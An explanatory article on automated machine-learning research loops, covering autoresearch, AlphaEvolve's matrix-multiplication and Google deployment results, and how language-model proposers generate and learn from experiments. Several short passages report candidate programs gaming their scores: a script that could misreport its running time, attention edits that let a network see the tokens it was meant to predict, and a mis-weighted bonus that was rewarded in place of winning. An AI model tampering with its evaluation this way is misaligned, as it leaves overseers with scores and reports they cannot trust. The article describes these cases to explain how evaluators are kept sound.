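# How automated machine-learning research loops work and where they stall

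## What an automated research loop is

An automated research loop is a program that runs experiments in a cycle without a person at each step. The program proposes a change to something, such as a piece of software or the design of a neural network, runs the changed version, scores the result and uses the score to choose the next change. The idea comes from evolutionary computation, which is decades old, and from tools that tune machine-learning systems automatically. It has spread quickly since 2023, when researchers began using large language models to write the changes.

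Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) is a small public example of an automated research loop. A language model edits a script that trains another, much smaller language model on a single graphics processor. The script trains the small model for five minutes, and separate code then measures how well the model predicts text it wasn't trained on. If the measurement improved, the edit stays; otherwise, the script reverts to its previous version. The loop runs about twelve experiments an hour, so a user who starts it in the evening has a log of roughly a hundred by morning.

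Each pass through the cycle is a round, and each edited script is a candidate. The language model that writes the edits is the proposer. The executor runs each candidate, here as a training job on one processor, and the evaluator is the code that scores the result. An archive stores past candidates and their scores. In autoresearch, according to a walkthrough by dgallitelli, the archive is a plain table of every experiment, including failures. A selection rule picks which archived candidate the next proposal builds on. Karpathy's rule, about the simplest possible, is to always build on the best script so far.

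### What the score measures

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors on example data. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, which controls the size of each step. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing and code, so it can produce both.

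Validation loss is a model's prediction error on text outside its training data, and lower is better. Language models process text in tokens, pieces a few letters long, and the usual loss is an average per token. That makes two models hard to compare if one of them cuts text into longer tokens, because longer tokens are harder to guess. Bits per byte removes the difference by spreading the loss over the bytes of the text:

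bits per byte = loss per token ÷ (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

Dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts the loss from natural-logarithm units to bits. A model with a loss of 2.9 per token, on text whose tokens average 4.2 bytes, scores 2.9 ÷ (0.693 × 4.2), or about 1.0 bits per byte. Karpathy chose this measure so that results would stay comparable after an edit to the vocabulary or the architecture.

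### The search problem

Write X for the search space, meaning every candidate that the proposer is able to express and allowed to try, and h(x) for the score of a candidate x. The task is to find

x\* = arg max h(x), over all x in X,

when the only way to learn h(x) is to run x. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the description of a Google DeepMind system that rewrites programs, define h as a function from a solution to one or more numbers, which the system tries to make as large as possible. Where a low number is good, as with validation loss, h(x) is simply the loss with a minus sign.

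The problem is hard because x has to be run. During training, the computer can calculate which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, which is why training works even with billions of weights. No such calculation exists for an edit like "replace this optimizer with that one", so the edit has to be tried. A loop is the wrong tool for a problem with convenient mathematical structure. For example, Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* lists linear programming as unsuitable because existing algorithms already give exact solutions.

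Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, writes out the cycle round by round. In the notation used here, the archive before round t holds the history Hₜ₋₁ of all earlier candidates with their measured scores, and the round consists of

xₜ ~ π(x | Hₜ₋₁)
yₜ = h(xₜ) + εₜ
Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ ∪ {(xₜ, yₜ)}

The symbol π stands for the proposer and the selection rule together, as a policy that uses the history to assign probabilities to possible next candidates. The measured score y differs from the true score h(x) by noise ε, because training involves random choices and two runs of the same script rarely end at exactly the same loss. The goal is to find x\*, the candidate with the highest expected score, which may not have the highest measured score. Li also defines the shortfall after N rounds as h(x\*) minus the best h(x) found so far. In practice nobody knows x\*, so when the logged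 scores stop improving, the search may have found the best candidate or may be stuck.

A toy example with invented numbers shows three rounds. The starting script trains a network of 8 layers and scores 1.000 bits per byte.

| Round | Builds on | Edit | Bits per byte | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | starting script | raise the learning rate from 0.02 to 0.03 | 0.990 | keep |
| 2 | script from round 1 | go from 8 layers to 12 | 1.004 | discard |
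| 3 | script from round 1 | halve the batch size | 0.984 | keep |

The deeper network in round 2 takes longer per training step, so it completes fewer steps in five minutes and performs worse. The loop removes the edit from the script but keeps the result and the step count in the archive. With that record in its prompt, the proposer in round 3 halves the batch size, the number of examples the network processes before each weight update, so that more steps fit into the five minutes. The script after round 3 contains the edits from rounds 1 and 3, and round 4 would start from there.

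The loop never tried the smaller batch with the old learning rate, so we can't tell whether the second gain depends on the first. If repeat runs of the same script differ by 0.005, the 0.006 improvement in round 3 could be mostly luck.

Keeping only the best script is one of many selection rules. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, makes new ones by altering or combining the better ones, scores them and drops the weaker ones. Programmers used to hand-write the alteration rules, as course notes from the University of Virginia explain, but in systems like AlphaEvolve a language model alters the candidates instead. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its own weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Google's AlphaChip learns to lay out chips this way. In AlphaEvolve and autoresearch, the proposer's weights stay fixed,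 while the archive used to build the prompt changes from round to round.

### Three widths of search

The narrowest loops tune a program's settings and leave the rest of the program unchanged. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) extracted fourteen such settings from Karpathy's script, including the number of layers (4 to 24), the weight decay (0 to 0.5) and a choice between six attention patterns. Each candidate is a list of fourteen values. Statistical methods older than language models search such spaces well. One of them, the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), models which regions have given good scores so far and samples more from those.

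Wider loops rewrite the program itself. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, evolved single functions of up to 20 lines, while its successor AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines across a whole file. Autoresearch also rewrites programs. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes another such loop at LinkedIn, which starts from a working production training pipeline and searches for improvements within a set budget of experiments. Neural architecture search falls between tuning and rewriting because it usually assembles networks from a fixed set of parts.

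The wider space contains the narrower one, but searching it did not give the best average score when Ferreira and colleagues compared methods on Karpathy's task. Each method had three runs of 24 hours' training time, from a starting score of about 0.991 bits per byte (lower is better). TPE, confined to the fourteen settings, averaged 0.9768. Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open language model, reached 0.9904 with the same settings, which is worse than picking values at random (0.9873), because it settled early into a small region near where it began. When allowed to edit the code, the same model reached 0.9814, and Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model at the time, reached 0.9770.

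Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code editing narrows the gap to the classical methods but doesn't close it. That seems a little harsh for Opus 4.6, whose distance from TPE is about a tenth of the spread between repeat runs, and stronger models have appeared since. But the experiment shows that a larger search space doesn't help by itself, because it also contains more ways to fail, and a proposer needs enough skill to avoid them.

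A proposer that may rewrite anything might still mostly adjust numbers. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,197 trials in which language-model agents could edit whole training programs. Of these, 157 (13%) were logged as architecture changes. They consider this a lower bound because some edits filed under other headings also changed the program's structure. They report that the agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as novel as the original Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Li found a more favourable result in 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video, where the choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores and the numeric settings 6%. However, that figure measures how much the choice mattered and is little evidence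 of invention. The formal search space in that study was a menu of six feature extractors, five encoders and four pooling methods, along with the training settings.

The widest loops also choose the research question. The AI Scientist, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), generates its own ideas, searches the literature, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. One of its papers scored above the average acceptance threshold for human authors at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. In the systems of this kind that *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) compares, a person had usually picked the question or the dataset, but the agents in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) received only a broad area. OpenAI's "automated research intern", announced in September 2026, is narrower by definition because it carries out well-defined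 tasks under human direction. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated researcher.

A loop can evaluate a training script by its validation loss, but no function measures whether a research question is interesting. Systems that choose their own questions therefore rely on judgement, often that of another language model. Judgements made before the experiment can mislead. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* cites a large study in which human readers rated language models' ideas as more novel than experts' ideas, and a follow-up in which that advantage vanished once people carried the ideas out.

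### Three conditions a task must meet

According to an analyst's summary in Fortune (2026), "the Karpathy Loop" consists of one file that the agent may modify, one metric that it can test objectively, and a fixed time limit for each experiment. Each part meets a more general requirement.

Candidates must be code or data, such as a sorting routine or a list of positions for the blocks on a chip, because the executor can't run anything else. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments, and Google Cloud's documentation says the user must start with working code, not a plain-language description.

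Runs must also be quick and inexpensive enough to do many of them, which Ning and colleagues call "affordable iteration". Speed matters because a result that arrives after the search ends cannot shape later proposals. In one of their tasks, each run had ten minutes on eight H100 processors, so 900 runs would take up to 1,200 processor-hours. AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 compute-hours on a single candidate, and at that rate a thousand candidates would take 100,000 compute-hours.

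The remaining condition, a score that people can trust, is the hardest to check from outside. Some scores are exact. If a program is supposed to multiply two matrices with 48 multiplications, a computer can verify the result and count the multiplications. Other scores are measurements that a candidate might corrupt, so Ning and colleagues kept the evaluator out of the files that the agents could edit. In a task that rewarded fast training, they timed each run from outside the script because the script could misreport its own running time.

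An accurate score may still reward the wrong thing. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* gives the example of a program that plays matches. Counting only wins gives the search too little information, so the user adds a small bonus for points scored, as a tie-breaker. If the bonus is too large, AlphaEvolve will evolve programs that score many points but lose matches.

Machine learning looks like a good fit because its experiments usually run entirely on a computer, which is also why *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* concentrates on it. The candidate is a program, the executor is a processor that anyone can rent, and the validation loss is computed automatically at the end of the run. In chemistry or biology, a robot or a technician has to carry out the experiment. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that systems centred on machine learning most commonly run experiments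 purely as code. Discovery Loop, a company that Jeff Dean and three colleagues founded, plans to start with machine learning and then extend the method to any learning loop "with measurable outcomes".

Automated research loops suit small models much better than large ones. Karpathy's script trains a network of about 50 million weights for five minutes, whereas the models that companies sell are thousands of times larger and train for weeks, so nobody can afford hundreds of full-size attempts. A loop has to work on the small model and use its validation loss as a proxy score, a measurement that takes little compute and stands in for the outcome that matters. An edit that lowers this loss may help only because training stops after five minutes, as the smaller batch did in the toy example, and may not improve a model that trains for weeks.

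## One round of AlphaEvolve, step by step

AlphaEvolve runs the same basic cycle as Karpathy's autoresearch, but it keeps a large archive, works on many candidates at once and accepts any task that the user can score with code. Google DeepMind announced it in May 2025. Novikov and colleagues illustrate a round with a program that trains a small neural network to classify images.

### What the user supplies

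The user starts with a complete program and an evaluator, a function named `evaluate` that runs the program and returns one or more scores. Comments mark the start and end of each block that AlphaEvolve may rewrite, and everything else stays fixed. In the image-classifier example, the marked blocks hold the imports, the network's definition and the list of training settings to try. The evaluator is outside these blocks, so AlphaEvolve can't change its code.

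The starting code can be as simple as one-line functions that return constants, as long as the evaluator can run and score it.

The user also chooses what kind of thing to evolve. If the goal is to pack spheres tightly, a candidate could be a list of coordinates, a function that constructs the list, or a program that searches for a good list for a fixed amount of time. Novikov and colleagues found that different choices suit different problems. They suspect that constructor functions work best for highly symmetric solutions, which a short function can describe, and that search programs work better for the rest.

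### A candidate's path through the loop

The controller, which coordinates the other parts, repeats six steps:

```
until the budget runs out:
    parent, inspirations = archive.select()
    prompt = build_prompt(parent, inspirations)
    edit   = proposer.write_edit(prompt)
    child  = apply_edit(edit, parent)
    scores = evaluator.score(child)
    archive.store(child, scores)
```

The parent is the program that the next edit will change. The inspirations are other archived programs, which the proposer receives as context but doesn't edit. AlphaEvolve's selection rule balances high scores against variety, using ideas from two older methods, island populations and MAP-Elites.

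In the example, the parent is an image classifier with three residual blocks, which are groups of layers with a shortcut connection around them. It classifies 86.2% of test images correctly. Its second score, based on the loss, is 0.387, and the average of the two is 0.624. The inspiration is a plainer network with 79.6% accuracy and an average score of 0.513.

The prompt contains both programs with their scores, instructions to improve the parent, and a description of the format for edits. The user can add background material, such as equations or whole research papers. AlphaEvolve can also vary the prompt's wording at random, or let a language model write some of the instructions. It keeps those instructions in a separate archive and evolves them alongside the programs, which Novikov and colleagues call meta-prompt evolution.

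The proposer first explains briefly that the network is small, so more capacity should help, and that some regularization should stop the larger network from memorizing its training images. It then gives two edits, each with the exact lines to find in the parent and the lines to replace them with. The first edit replaces the three residual blocks with six. The second switches the optimizer from Adam to AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. This format lets the proposer change a few lines of a long file without copying out the rest. For very short programs, AlphaEvolve can have the proposer rewrite the whole program instead.

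The controller applies both edits to the parent to produce the child. The evaluator then trains the child and measures its scores. The user can set up an evaluation cascade that starts with small, easy cases, which filters out most faulty programs before the full test. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to express in code, such as a program's simplicity, and its grades count as additional scores.

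The child enters the archive with its scores, and later rounds may select it as a parent or an inspiration. Novikov and colleagues don't give this child's scores. The argument for the change was plausible, but only the run can show whether six blocks beat three.

Using several scores can help even when the user cares about only one. Programs that do well on different measures tend to have different structures, so including them in prompts gives the proposer more varied examples.

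AlphaEvolve's rounds overlap, with language models writing new candidates while a cluster of machines evaluates earlier ones. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, a worker that picks up a candidate in the commercial version receives a lock token and must return it with the scores, which prevents two workers from scoring the same candidate. The worker can also attach short notes in plain language, for example that the program passed all its tests but slowed down on a large dataset. AlphaEvolve gives these notes to the language model for later edits.

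### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, the 2023 predecessor, already combined a language model with an evolving archive of programs. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one Python function, up to 20 lines | a whole file in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Evaluating a candidate | at most 20 minutes on one CPU | hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
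| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
| Language models | small, with no benefit from larger ones | frontier models, with better results from stronger ones |
| Material in the prompt | earlier solutions | earlier solutions, feedback and background |
| Scores | one | one or more |

A stronger proposer produces fewer useless candidates, so AlphaEvolve needs fewer samples and can test each one for longer. This matters for tasks like training a neural network, where a 20-minute run on one CPU shows very little.

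The table describes typical behaviour and isn't a controlled experiment, since almost everything changed between the two systems at once.

### Faster matrix multiplication

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is about multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The ordinary method uses 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

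Additions don't count because the entries can themselves be large blocks, which take far more work to multiply than to add. A method that multiplies 4×4 matrices with r multiplications can multiply n×n matrices in roughly n^(log₄ r) operations. Reducing r from 49 to 48 lowers the exponent from about 2.807 to about 2.792.

Methods of this kind have a common form:

AB = L₁(A)·R₁(B)·P₁ + L₂(A)·R₂(B)·P₂ + … + Lᵣ(A)·Rᵣ(B)·Pᵣ

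Each L(A) is a weighted sum of the entries of A, and each R(B) is a weighted sum of the entries of B. Multiplying L(A) by R(B) counts as one multiplication. The fixed matrix P determines how much of that product is added to each entry of the answer. The number of terms, r, is the rank of the decomposition. With 4×4 matrices and 48 terms, the task is to find 2,304 coefficients that satisfy 4,096 equations.

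Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a simple program that searches for those coefficients and evolved the program, rather than asking the language model for the coefficients themselves. The starting version applies an ordinary training procedure to the algebra problem. It fills the decomposition with random numbers, measures how far it is from a correct one, and adjusts the numbers step by step to reduce the error.

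To score a candidate, the evaluator ran the search program on several matrix sizes, with many random starting points for each. It recorded the lowest rank reached at each size and the fraction of starts that reached it. Ranks are whole numbers and rarely improve, so the fraction helps separate programs that reach the same rank. If two programs both reach rank 49, but one succeeds from 30% of its starting points and the other from 5%, the first scores higher and the loop can build on it.

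A numerical search normally ends with values like 0.4998, which satisfy the equations only approximately. The evaluator rounded every value to the nearest integer or half-integer, so a successful decomposition would be exact. The language model's prompt included an instruction to encourage values close to integers or half-integers.

After 15 mutations, the final program differed from the original in almost every part. AlphaEvolve had changed the optimizer and the starting values, and had added random noise that faded during the run. It had also added a term to the error measure that pulled coefficients towards integers and half-integers, which made them more likely to still work after the rounding. The number of adjustable settings had grown from two to thirteen. Many of these techniques are common in neural network training, but together they worked better than the specialized solvers researchers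 had built for this problem.

The program found a decomposition of rank 48 for 4×4 matrices with complex numbers. It also lowered the number of multiplications for other sizes, such as from 93 to 90 for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×6 matrix. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 14 of the 54 sizes tested and matched it for 38, so it fell short on the other two. The 3×3 case stayed at 23 multiplications. For some sizes the researchers put their own ideas into the starting program, but the 4×4 result came from the simple version.

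### What others have found since

Novikov and colleagues seem to be wrong to call AlphaEvolve the first method to reach 48 multiplications for 4x4 complex matrices. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, note that Igor Kaporin, whose paper appeared in November 2024, had earlier announced a similar result.

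The two methods are different, though, and AlphaEvolve's has turned out to be more useful. Any decomposition can be rewritten in a new basis. For invertible matrices U, V and W,

(UAV⁻¹)(VBW⁻¹) = U(AB)W⁻¹,

so a method for the left-hand side also yields AB, with the same number of multiplications but different coefficients. Dumas and colleagues found a change of basis that removes all the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's decomposition and leaves only fractions. Complex arithmetic is slower than real arithmetic, so this made the method more practical for ordinary matrices.

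In *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026) gave a general procedure for finding such a rewriting, which either constructs a version with fractions or proves that none exists. They proved that Kaporin's method has no equivalent in real numbers and that AlphaEvolve's has none in integers alone.

Fast methods tend to accumulate larger rounding errors than the ordinary method. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) searched among the equivalent versions for one with smaller errors. In their tests, the version they found was almost always more accurate than the other fast methods they compared, but it uses slightly more additions than their first version.

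Nobody has published a general method with 47 multiplications. University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm* still gives 48 as the best known rank. Epoch AI, which poses 47 as an open challenge in *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, says few researchers believe that 48 is the minimum. Lower counts exist under special conditions. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, reached 47 in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* gives a program with 46 multiplications, but methods like this rely on the entries being plain numbers, for which ab = ba. Blocks of a larger matrix don't obey that rule, so the method can't be applied recursively.

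In 2026, AlphaEvolve was applied to matrix multiplication again, this time to the exponent ω, the smallest power for which multiplying very large n×n matrices takes about n^ω operations. The 4×4 result gives an upper bound of 2.792 on ω, well above the 2.371339 that researchers had already reached by a more theoretical method. That method ends in a large numerical optimization problem, and any valid solution to it proves an upper bound on ω.

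In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues first wrote a new optimizer by hand. It could handle a version of the problem with about 7 million parameters, compared with about 25,000 for the previous record, and it lowered the bound on the exponent by about 0.000097. They then let AlphaEvolve edit the optimizer. Each candidate ran for about five hours on one GPU, starting from the best solution its parent had found. This brought the total improvement to 0.000162 and the new bound to 2.371177. AlphaEvolve therefore contributed about 40% of the gain. A separate program checked the solution using exact fractions to rule out rounding errors.

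The record lasted about two months, until OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, in October 2026. Shpilka (2026) wrote an outside account of the method in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November OpenAI released a preprint with a proof that 9/4 is the exact value. A computer has checked part of that proof, as Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The drop from 2.371177 to 2.25 is about 750 times as large as the August improvement. Dupont and colleagues had written that larger gains would probably need new mathematical ideas. Their loop could improve the solver for an existing technique, but the score did not reward looking for a different technique.

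### Open problems in mathematics

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems that ask for an object with some extreme property. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, suggested most of the open problems on which it made progress and advised on how to formulate them.

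Here too, the candidates were usually search programs. Each had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far. Programs that appeared early in the run tended to make large gains from a random start, while later ones specialized in fine adjustments. The final construction often came from several programs run in sequence.

Most of the improvements are small. In the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping, AlphaEvolve raised the best known number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. It also lowered an upper bound in a problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924. But anyone can check these constructions without trusting the program that found them.

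### Deployments at Google

The engineering tasks in the white paper are harder for outsiders to check because the measurements come from Google's own machines. The tasks differ in how much testing the solutions went through after the loop scored them and before they were used.

Google's cluster manager, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of processor capacity can't accept more jobs even if half its memory is free, and engineers call the leftover memory stranded. AlphaEvolve evolved the formula that helps Borg rank the machines available for a job. If c is the job's processor requirement divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and m is the same ratio for memory, the formula is

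score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m).

The first two terms favour machines with plenty of free capacity. The last two have their smallest sum when c and m are equal, so they favour machines where the job would take similar shares of the free cores and memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 10 cores and 40 GB free has c = m = 0.2 and scores −2.4. A machine with 4 cores and 80 GB free has c = 0.5 and m = 0.1, and scores −5.8. The second machine would have 2 cores and 72 GB of memory left, much of which might go unused.

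During the search, the evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Novikov and colleagues then tested the formula on recent workloads that the loop hadn't used. It beat the existing formula, and Google then rolled it out to all its data centres. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator and showed that the formula recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. By the May 2025 announcement, it had been in use for more than a year. The team preferred AlphaEvolve to deep reinforcement learning for this task partly because engineers can read and debug a seven-line function.

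The second deployment involved a kernel, a low-level program that runs one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models. It cuts each matrix into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the details of the chip. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that picks the size. The researchers collected real matrix shapes from the kernel's users, gave half to the loop and held out the other half for testing. The score was the kernel's measured running time on Google's chips.

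The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule had, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The two figures are consistent if the kernel accounts for roughly a twentieth of training time. The work took days of automated experiments. Engineers would have needed several months according to the white paper by Novikov and colleagues, or weeks according to the announcement.

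In both cases the search space contained no incorrect programs, a property the white paper calls correctness by construction. Borg first selects the machines that can run a job, and the evolved formula only ranks those. The tiling rule sets how a multiplication is divided, but the kernel still computes the same product. A bad candidate could waste capacity or time, but it couldn't send a job to a machine without enough memory or return a wrong matrix. The evaluator therefore only had to measure how well a candidate performed, which is much easier than proving that it works.

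In the other two tasks, AlphaEvolve could produce incorrect candidates, so each candidate had to be checked. One task was to speed up FlashAttention, a kernel for the attention operation central to the Transformer. AlphaEvolve edited the kernel's compiler-generated intermediate code, which engineers don't normally touch. The evaluator compared every candidate with the original on random inputs. Random tests can miss rare errors, so human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The kernel ran 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs ran 15% faster. These gains apply to one model configuration on GPUs, and the white paper presents them as a demonstration and doesn't report a deployment.

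The last task was to improve an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the TPU. AlphaEvolve found and removed some unnecessary bits, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. The change went into an upcoming TPU, but its practical value was small because the software that turns circuit descriptions into chip designs had independently found the same redundancy.

### Which parts matter

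To find out which parts of AlphaEvolve contribute to its results, Novikov and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time. For matrix multiplication they tested five reduced versions:

- one that always edits the starting program, with no evolution
- one with no background material in the prompt
- one without meta-prompt evolution
- one that can change only the error measure and not the whole file
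- one that uses a single small language model

All five did worse than the full system. On the kissing number problem they tested only the first two, with the same outcome.

The comparison with no evolution is the most informative for automated research loops in general. It shows that using the archive gives better results than asking a language model for the same improvement thousands of times and keeping the best answer.

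However, the evidence from the ablations is thin. It covers two mathematical tasks, with three runs per setting, and none of the engineering problems. Novikov and colleagues also didn't compare their selection rule with a simpler one, such as always building on the best program, and they didn't test a conventional optimization method with the same amount of computing. The second omission matters because a conventional method did at least as well as the language models on Karpathy's training script.

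The models have also changed since the 2025 system, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash for most proposals and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. A stronger model might depend less on the archive or the prompt, or might make better use of them.

### The commercial release

Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a cloud service that outside users can run on their own problems. The service writes the candidates and stores the archive, while the user's machines run and score each candidate. A search stops after 100 candidates by default. According to Google Cloud, users can raise this limit to 100,000, but a search can have at most 30 candidates in progress at a time and can last at most seven days. If each candidate took five hours to evaluate, as in the work on ω, a search could evaluate about 1,000 candidates in seven days.

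The documentation recommends scores that vary smoothly instead of a plain pass or fail. It also advises users to keep a program under about 5,000 lines and to track no more than three to five scores.

Users may choose one or two language models and set the share of proposals that each one writes. Otherwise, the service uses a default, which it has updated three times since June 2026. The default was Gemini 2.5 Flash for searches created before June 30 and is Gemini 4 Argon for those created since October 26. Anyone repeating an earlier search therefore has to specify the model, or the same program and evaluator would run with a different model.

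## How language models propose the next experiment

The proposer in a loop has to write changes that run and have some chance of raising the score. Before language models, the usual tool for evolving code was genetic programming, which changes programs at random, for example by replacing one part with newly generated code. Random changes work badly on code because one wrong variable name can stop a program from running, although they work reasonably well on neural network weights, where a small change usually changes the output only slightly.

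Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, compared random edits with a language model's edits on a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They misnamed up to four variables and, as a fifth bug, changed the divisor to three. A single edit had to fix every bug. The success rate of random edits fell exponentially as bugs were added, as it would if each repair were an independent guess, and none of 100,000 attempts fixed all five. If a random edit repairs a given bug 1% of the time, it repairs five at once about once in 10 billion attempts. A small language model could fix all five in one edit. It was trained on changes that programmers had saved on GitHub, which often alter several related lines together. Its success rate fell mainly when the fifth bug was added, which was a different kind of mistake from the other four.

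Current models need no special training on edits, and they can draw on techniques from the research literature. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 had proposed mixing each token's representation with those of the two or three tokens before it. This closely resembles the "canon layer", a recently published design that the model had not looked up. Unlike a program that makes random edits, a language model can also respond to an error message. When an edit didn't fit the existing code, Si and colleagues' system sent the log back to the model and prompted it for a correction, up to twice.

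### What the proposer reads and writes

Besides earlier programs and their scores, a prompt can include more detailed feedback that points to a specific fix. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built a loop that writes programs to find DNA motifs, the short patterns where gene-controlling proteins attach. For each protein, the evaluator reported the score and the pattern width the program chose. If the score was low and the program chose a width of 17 where an established tool chose 7, it was fairly clear that the width needed fixing. In a simple version of the loop, replacing the per-protein details with one overall score lowered the average result from 0.846 to 0.811.

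The proposing model can output an edit to the code, as in AlphaEvolve, or an idea in plain language that a coding model then implements. Plain-language ideas let researchers compare proposers without comparing their programming skills, but a good idea can score zero because the coding model failed to implement it. In one test by Si and colleagues, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran successfully when the same model wrote the code, and 42% did when GPT-5 wrote it. Smith's proposer had to write a hypothesis and a numerical prediction before its code, and afterwards explain any difference between the prediction and the result.

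### Searching with executed ideas

Si and colleagues wanted to know whether language models have better research ideas when they can see how their earlier ideas turned out. They set up two tasks:

- **Pre-training:** improve a script that trains a language model of 124 million weights from scratch. Each candidate trained for 25 minutes, and its score was 1 divided by the validation loss.
- **Post-training:** improve a script that trains an existing model of 1.5 billion weights to solve mathematics problems. The starting script used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers and makes the better ones more likely. The score was the highest accuracy on a validation set during a fixed training time.

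In Si and colleagues' system, one model wrote the ideas and the code, and a scheduler sent the programs to a cluster of GPUs. Early in development, several of these programs changed the attention mechanism in a way that gave the network access to the tokens it was supposed to predict. The researchers therefore wrote a fixed evaluation function that had the network predict one token at a time.

The search begins with a batch of new ideas. In each later round, the model writes part of the batch by exploitation and the rest by exploration. For exploitation, it is given ideas that beat the starting script and told to write variants that combine their strengths. For exploration, it is given a random sample of earlier ideas and told to write something completely different. Exploitation starts at 50% of the batch, or 40 ideas in a batch of 80, and its share grows over the rounds.

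The best results after ten rounds were well above the starting scripts:

| | Starting script | Loop | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training time to a loss of 3.28 | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human post-training result comes from a Stanford class leaderboard. The loop's lead of 0.6 percentage points is close to a tie, since both the loop and the students selected solutions by validation accuracy, without a held-out test. On pre-training, the loop was far behind a public record that people had been improving since 2024.

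Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the two winning solutions in round 2. It discovered that GRPO worked better in this setting without two of its correction steps, importance reweighting and clipping. It reached 69.4% by tuning that version and never improved on that score. Claude Opus 4.5 found the other winning solution, for pre-training, in round 9 by combining architecture changes with tuned settings and an average of the network's recent weights. It was the only one of the three models that kept improving with more rounds.

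Si and colleagues compared a search that used GPT-5 to generate three batches of 80 ideas with 240 independent ideas from the same model. The search was ahead as soon as the model could see earlier results.

### Why the average can rise while the best idea doesn't improve

In that search, the proposer's weights stayed fixed. Si and colleagues then used GRPO to train an open model, Qwen3-30B, on the results of its own ideas. On the pre-training task, the model wrote 128 ideas per round, and each ran on eight GPUs, so a batch needed 1,024 GPUs at once. The reward for each idea was its score, or zero if the code failed.

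The average reward rose on both tasks. On the post-training task, average accuracy went from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, with failures counted as zero. But the best score in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend.

A toy example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A safe idea always scores 50%. A bold idea scores 70% if it works, but its code fails four times out of five, so it averages 14%. At first, the model proposes each kind half the time:

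average = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 14% = 32%

Among 128 ideas, at least one bold idea will almost certainly work, so the best score is 70%. GRPO makes ideas more likely when they score above their group's average, which favours the safe idea. Suppose that after training only 1% of proposals are bold. The average is now almost 50%, but the chance that any of the 128 ideas scores 70% has fallen to

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.2)¹²⁸ ≈ 23%.

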